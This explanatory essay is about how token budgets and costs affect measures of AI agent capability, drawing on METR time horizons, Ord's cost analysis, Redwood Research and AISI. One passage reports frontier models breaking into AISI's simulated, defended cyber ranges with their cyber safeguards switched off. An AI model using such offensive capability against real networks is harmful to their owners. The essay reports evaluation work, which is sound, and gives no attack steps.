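METR avoids using an agent's spending as a measure of difficulty. Its best-known statistic, the 50% time horizon, is the human time of tasks on which an agent has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled people to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each agent six times per task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is human time, the curve has the form

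P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*))

where *a* reflects the agent's ability (a different *a* from the exponent above) and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% where the exponent is zero, which gives a horizon of 2^(*a*/*b*). For an 80% chance, the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(ln 4/*b*). With *b* = 0.6, chosen for illustration, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

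An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds, on average, about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time predicts an agent's average success over many tasks much better than its success on a particular one.

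METR also distinguishes a long task from a large amount of work. It counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work between them. Running an agent on all 1,000 would cost about 1,000 times as much as running it on one, but the problems would be no harder.

METR's human times probably overstate how long a task would take people who work with the code every day, because its contractors know the code less well. METR also warns that its current tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

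Even a scale based on human time depends on the token budget. On its hacking challenges, AISI measures a model's 80% horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model's success rate on it is 80%. For one recent model, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. For the most capable models, it increased from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

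The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, measured with the 2.5-million-token limit. AISI later found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. Newer models make better use of large budgets, so a low limit hides more of their ability than of older models'.

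These differences grow quickly in a forecast. A doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 in a year. If the trend is 60% steeper, the doubling time is about 2.9 months and the multiplier is 17. For the same models, the low-budget forecaster would start from 2 hours and predict a horizon of about 12 hours a year later, while the high-budget forecaster would start from 14 hours and predict about 240 hours. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, so this is only an illustration.

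### Whether the price of capability is rising

Time horizons leave out cost. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether agents were managing longer tasks only because people were spending much more on them (*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*). If so, agents might become too expensive to use just as they became able to do a full day's work.

METR tries to measure the best a model can do, so it keeps running agents until their performance has clearly stopped improving. Its spending was sometimes just enough to reach that point and sometimes many times more than necessary, so the total is not a reliable measure of how much a model needs to perform at its best. If one model's test costs five times as much as another's, METR may just have let the first model run for longer.

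Ord used a chart METR published with its GPT-5 results, which shows the horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending per task. He calculated an hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the model's horizon by the time the task takes a person. The lowest hourly cost on a model's curve is its "sweet spot". Sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

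Costs rose steeply beyond the sweet spot. Ord put GPT-5 at about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. The shorter task therefore costs about $10 and the longer one $240, which is about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate.

Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and listed several problems. The chart covered only a few models. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, an expensive predecessor. Some curves also jumped at the end because the model did not submit its answer until its budget had almost run out, though it could have done so earlier.

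Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a rising bill can have two causes. Agents may be doing larger tasks, or they may be using more compute for each unit of human work. Only the second makes agents less competitive with people. The distinction is easier to see if we write the bill as a product:

AI cost = human hours × human hourly wage × *r*

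where *r* is the AI's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same task. At $120 an hour and a share of 3%, the figures are:

| | One-hour task | Eight-hour task, same share | Eight-hour task, larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cost | $120 | $960 | $960 |
| AI cost as a share, *r* | 3% | 3% | 12% |
| AI cost | $3.60 | $28.80 | $115.20 |

In the middle column the bill is 8 times as high, but the agent is just as efficient as before. In the last column it is 32 times as high, with a factor of 8 from the size of the task and a factor of 4 from greater use of compute. Someone who sees only the total can't tell how much each factor contributed.

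Redwood Research suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from larger tasks, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts used invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it.

The 3% in the table comes from a later analysis of METR's public data, which compared the cost of each model's runs with the human cost on tasks the model had solved near its 50% horizon. For the leading models, the median was roughly 3% of the human cost, and it did not rise from one leading model to the next. When the analysis counted only successes that cost at most 1/32 of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three months.

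Much of the disagreement with Ord arises because the two methods count different costs. In the chart Ord used, each level of spending is a limit that applies to every task, and any run that would cost more counts as a failure. A horizon of an hour or two requires a limit high enough to pay for some expensive successes on much longer tasks, because those successes pull the fitted curve upwards. Dividing that limit by the horizon treats a typical task as if it cost as much as the most expensive one. For GPT-5, the median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost about $1.29.

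The 3% figure underestimates what a buyer pays for a finished task because it leaves out failures. If an agent succeeds half the time and the buyer retries until it does, there will be an average of one failed run per success. If a success costs $3.60 and a failure costs, say, $10, a one-hour task costs $13.60, or about 11% of the human price. The buyer also has to recognise failed runs, and paying a person to check the work could cost more than all the tokens. However, the analysis probably overestimated token prices, because it assumed that half the tokens were output, whereas agents mostly reread input, which is cheaper.

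AISI's power law supports Redwood Research's side of the argument. If the minimum number of tokens needed to complete a task rises no faster than the time a human takes, the most token-efficient successful runs use no more tokens per human hour on long tasks than on short ones. But Ord's concern still applies near the limit of a model's ability, where each further gain costs more than the last. On FrontierMath, for instance, increasing the budget tenfold raised the score by about 12 points.

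METR (2026) later proposed directly measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. The budget includes labour, computing power for experiments and the agent's tokens. METR notes that the method works best where more work brings fairly smooth gains.

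The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% cut in training time took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, although the estimate is very uncertain. Most of those hours went into ideas that didn't work.

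METR then let several models work alone on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no improvement that held up when METR checked. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Every model had the same problem and the same maximum budget, so the differences in results came from the models. Newer models have since been released and may well do better.

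### Two bills from late 2026

AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks, shows that a hard task can be cheap. AISI worked with a security company for five months to build and secure the range, called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

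Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a set-up error gave them some extra access at the start, so a real attack on a similar network might cost more.

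Human time can't be reliably estimated from these bills by assuming that a run costs a fixed share of what a human would, because that share depends on the model and on how a particular run goes. At $120 an hour and a share of 3%, the $168 run would imply a task of about 47 hours, the $429 run 119 hours and the $50 run 14 hours, even though the network was the same each time.

Progress on the ranges was also much faster than one would expect from comparing costs. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. By December, two models could reliably break into a much better defended network.

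OpenAI's own use of AI shows that, conversely, ordinary work can be expensive. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Spread over an eight-hour day, that is $168 about every 34 minutes. Few people would consider half an hour of everyday research as hard as breaking into AISI's most secure network.

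The bill for OpenAI's researchers has also grown far too fast to reflect the difficulty of their work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* put the median at just over $600 a day and the 90th percentile at over $7,000. The median rose about fourfold between the two publications. Emberson found a similar rate of growth for researchers' use as a whole in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Researchers often run several agents at once and give them more complex tasks than before, and both raise the total.

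The agents improved over the same year. OpenAI estimates that in October they completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Spending per researcher rose even as tasks that would take a person the same amount of time became easier for agents.

Applying the 3% share to $2,400 a day would give about 670 hours of human work per researcher per day. OpenAI expects a smaller research speedup than such measures imply. The 3% describes successful runs on well-defined tasks, while a researcher's bill also covers failures, abandoned ideas and questions nobody would have paid a person to answer. Running its own models may also cost OpenAI much less than the list price.

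### What a forecaster should record

Most of these errors come from keeping a single total, and an evaluator could avoid them by recording a little more about each run.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Why the run ended: success, wrong answer, giving up, token limit or time limit | Censored runs look like proof of inability |
| Tokens used at the first correct answer, as well as at the end | Checking and waiting after the answer count as part of the task |
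| Input, stored input, output and reasoning tokens separately | A change in prices or caching looks like a change in the task |
| Model version, effort setting, harness and date | Savings from a new model look like easier tasks |
| Number of attempts, and whether the agent learned which answers were wrong | Extra guesses look like extra ability |
| Tasks that no agent solved, with the largest budget tried | The longest tasks disappear from the trend |
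| Human time, and whether someone measured or only estimated it | Errors in the human figure look like changes in AI efficiency |

Tokens and money are both worth reporting. Token counts can be used to compare runs after prices have changed, while people decide whether to use an agent based on what it costs. A forecaster should track the agent's cost as a share of the human cost over time, with and without failed runs, to distinguish larger tasks from heavier use of compute.

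AISI is also working on a "minimum informative budget", the token limit above which a model stops solving new tasks. Finding it takes many tokens, but an evaluator can raise the limit for only the runs that reached it. If 100 tasks have one run each and 20 of those runs stop at a limit of 5 million tokens, continuing the 20 to 50 million would use at most another 900 million tokens. Rerunning all 100 from the start with the higher limit could use 5 billion. Resuming the stopped runs is better than restarting them, because a restart gives those tasks a second chance that the others didn't get.
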